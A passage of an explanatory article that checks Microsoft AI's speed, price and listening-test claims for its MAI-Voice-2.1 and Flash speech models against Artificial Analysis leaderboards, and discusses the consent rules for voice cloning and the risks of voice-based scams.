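The 55% speed claim can't be a comparison with MAI-Voice-2.1 if Microsoft measured it the same way as the latencies on the product page, because Flash's 45 milliseconds is 92% less than MAI-Voice-2.1's 550. The July version of Flash is a more likely baseline. That model took about 100 milliseconds if the 55% is a drop in delay, or about 70 if it is a rise in speed.

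But this doesn't fit Microsoft's other claims very well. MAI-Voice-2-Flash was twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2, which would put MAI-Voice-2 at 140 to 200 milliseconds. MAI-Voice-2.1, at 550 milliseconds, would then be much slower than the model it replaced. Microsoft may have compared total generation time in one case and the delay before the first sound in another.

The cost claim can't refer to Microsoft's own models either. Flash is 32% cheaper than MAI-Voice-2.1 and costs the same as its predecessor. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave prices for four rivals, which allow a rough check:

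| Model | Per million characters | Per hour of speech | Saving with Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (Google) | $18.30 | $0.91 | 18% |
| Fun-Realtime-TTS (Alibaba) | $27.59 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Realtime TTS 1.5 Max (Inworld) | $35.00 | $1.73 | 57% |
| Sonic 3.5 (Cartesia) | $39.00 | $1.93 | 62% |

A 60% saving implies a rival price of $37.50, so Microsoft was probably comparing Flash with models like Inworld's and Cartesia's. A company would save far less by choosing Flash over Google's model. Some models are much cheaper. Kokoro, a small model with openly available weights, cost $0.65 per million characters in June, or about 3 cents an hour, though listeners rated it well below the leaders.

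### Microsoft's own listening tests

Listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2.1 to MAI-Voice-2 in 58.9% of 5,032 judgments. The sample is too large for chance to explain the lead, but Microsoft ran the test itself and doesn't say how it chose the voices and sentences. MAI-Voice-2 had a larger lead over MAI-Voice-1, winning 72.1% of 2,500 comparisons.

Microsoft also compared its voices with recordings of people. In a test with 4,000 listeners, 50.3% rated the synthetic voice "equally or more human-like" and 49.7% rated the human recording more human-like. The 50.3% includes ties. If a tenth of all answers were ties, only about 40% would have rated the synthetic voice more human-like, compared with about 50% for the human recording.

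In Microsoft's June test of MAI-Voice-2, 45.5% of 2,222 responses across 11 languages favoured the synthetic speech, 44% favoured the human recording and 10.5% were ties. Counting ties in favour of the synthetic speech, as Microsoft did in October, would raise the June result to 56%, which is higher than the October result. This doesn't show that the voices got worse, because listeners in June chose the speech they preferred, while those in October judged which sounded more human. The October result also combined MAI-Voice-2.1 with the faster Flash model.

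The product page includes a quiz with the claim that two in three listeners mistook a synthetic voice for the real one. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many clips listeners chose from. If each listener had to find one real voice among three, random guessing would give the same result.

### Blind comparisons on Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis runs listening tests that no single developer controls. A listener plays two clips of the same text in random order, without knowing which models made them, and has to choose one. Most votes behind the published ratings come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

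The firm then uses a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model to find the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. It reports them on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model should win:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* covered 84 models in late June. Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-TTS led with 1224 points, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with 1222, a preview of Inworld's Realtime TTS-2 with 1212, Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 with 1203 and xAI's model with 1200. With a 24-point gap, listeners should prefer Alibaba's model to xAI's only about 53% of the time.

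By the same formula, the 58.9% preference for MAI-Voice-2.1 over MAI-Voice-2 corresponds to a lead of about 63 points. A gain that size would move a model up several places near the top of the June list, but MAI-Voice-2.1's rank can't be calculated from it because MAI-Voice-2 wasn't in the top five and its rating there is unknown.

A model can do well in such a test because listeners like the actor whose voice it uses. Artificial Analysis therefore runs two versions. In the Provider Voice Arena, each model uses up to eight of its developer's voices, with male and female speakers and US and British accents. In the Controlled Voice Arena, every model clones the same professionally recorded voices, so the result depends more on pacing, pronunciation and naturalness.

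Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* ranks ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 first in the provider test, with a rating of 1341. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS led the controlled test in September with 1177, according to a Wallstreetcn news item that credits the Shanghai Securities News. Artificial Analysis calculates each ranking separately, so the 164-point difference doesn't mean that ElevenLabs' model is better. Ratings also change over time. In an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had 1204, and ElevenLabs' previous model, Eleven v3, was third with 1176.

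There appears to be no outside listening test of MAI-Voice-2.1 or Flash. Microsoft AI's product page cites only internal tests for the voices, although its page for the transcription models prominently displays their Artificial Analysis results. Microsoft would probably have mentioned a first place in speech generation, but its silence doesn't prove that the voices ranked poorly.

An agent also needs to pronounce words correctly, as well as have a voice that listeners prefer. Artificial Analysis has a separate pronunciation test in which at least three reviewers judge almost every clip. The sentences include words whose pronunciation depends on their meaning, as in a bandage "wound" around a "wound", and sequences that the model must speak exactly, such as email addresses. The garage could make a similar test from its own prices, registration numbers and car models, because reading a registration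 number correctly matters more than sounding pleasant.

### Cloning a voice from a few seconds of speech

Both October models can imitate a speaker from a short recording without further training. Microsoft AI's product page gives the sample length as five seconds. For MAI-Voice-2, the launch post recommended 5 to 60 seconds, while Microsoft's developer documentation specifies 10 to 120, so a longer clip is probably safer.

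Cloning has ordinary uses. The garage could give its agent its receptionist's voice, and a publisher could correct one sentence in an audiobook without calling the narrator back. Microsoft AI also lists creating voices for people with speech impairments as a use. They could keep a version of their own voice if they had a recording of it.

Anyone can use the ready-made voices, but cloning requires Microsoft's permission. For MAI-Voice-2, a developer has to:

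1. apply to Microsoft for access and wait for approval
2. upload a statement in which the speaker consents, recorded in the speaker's own voice
3. upload the clip that the model should imitate
4. create a voice profile and use it to generate speech

According to 李, the new models also have consent safeguards. These make casual misuse much harder because a stranger can't just paste a clip from social media into Microsoft's service. Microsoft can also tell from the application which customer is responsible for a cloned voice.

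In June, Microsoft AI went further and wrote that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible". That claim is too strong, because a dishonest customer who gained approval could submit a consent statement made with another company's cloning software. Comparing the statement with the sample might not expose this, since both would sound like the same person. Consent to cloning also doesn't cover every later use of the voice. For example, a receptionist who agreed to let a cloned voice greet callers may not have agreed to its use in political advertisements.

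Microsoft's rules also apply only to its own models. In June, Artificial Analysis counted 15 text-to-speech models with openly available weights, which anyone can run on their own computer. In September, *Open TTS Leaderboard* (darrowoflykos, eustlb and colleagues, 2026) introduced a ranking of open models that evaluates voice cloning as well as ordinary speech. A criminal whose application Microsoft rejects can use an open model instead, without approval or a record of consent.

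People have already used cloned voices to deceive the public. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. Scammers can also imitate a relative's voice to ask for money urgently.

Many scams don't need a cloned voice. Someone pretending to be from a bank's fraud department can use any convincing professional voice, including a ready-made one, because the victim doesn't know what that employee sounds like. Consent rules don't prevent this, because the actor behind a ready-made voice has licensed it.

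If listeners can barely tell Microsoft's voices from recordings of people, a familiar or natural voice is weak evidence of who is calling. If a caller asks a garage to send a refund to a new bank account, the garage should call the customer back on the number it already has.
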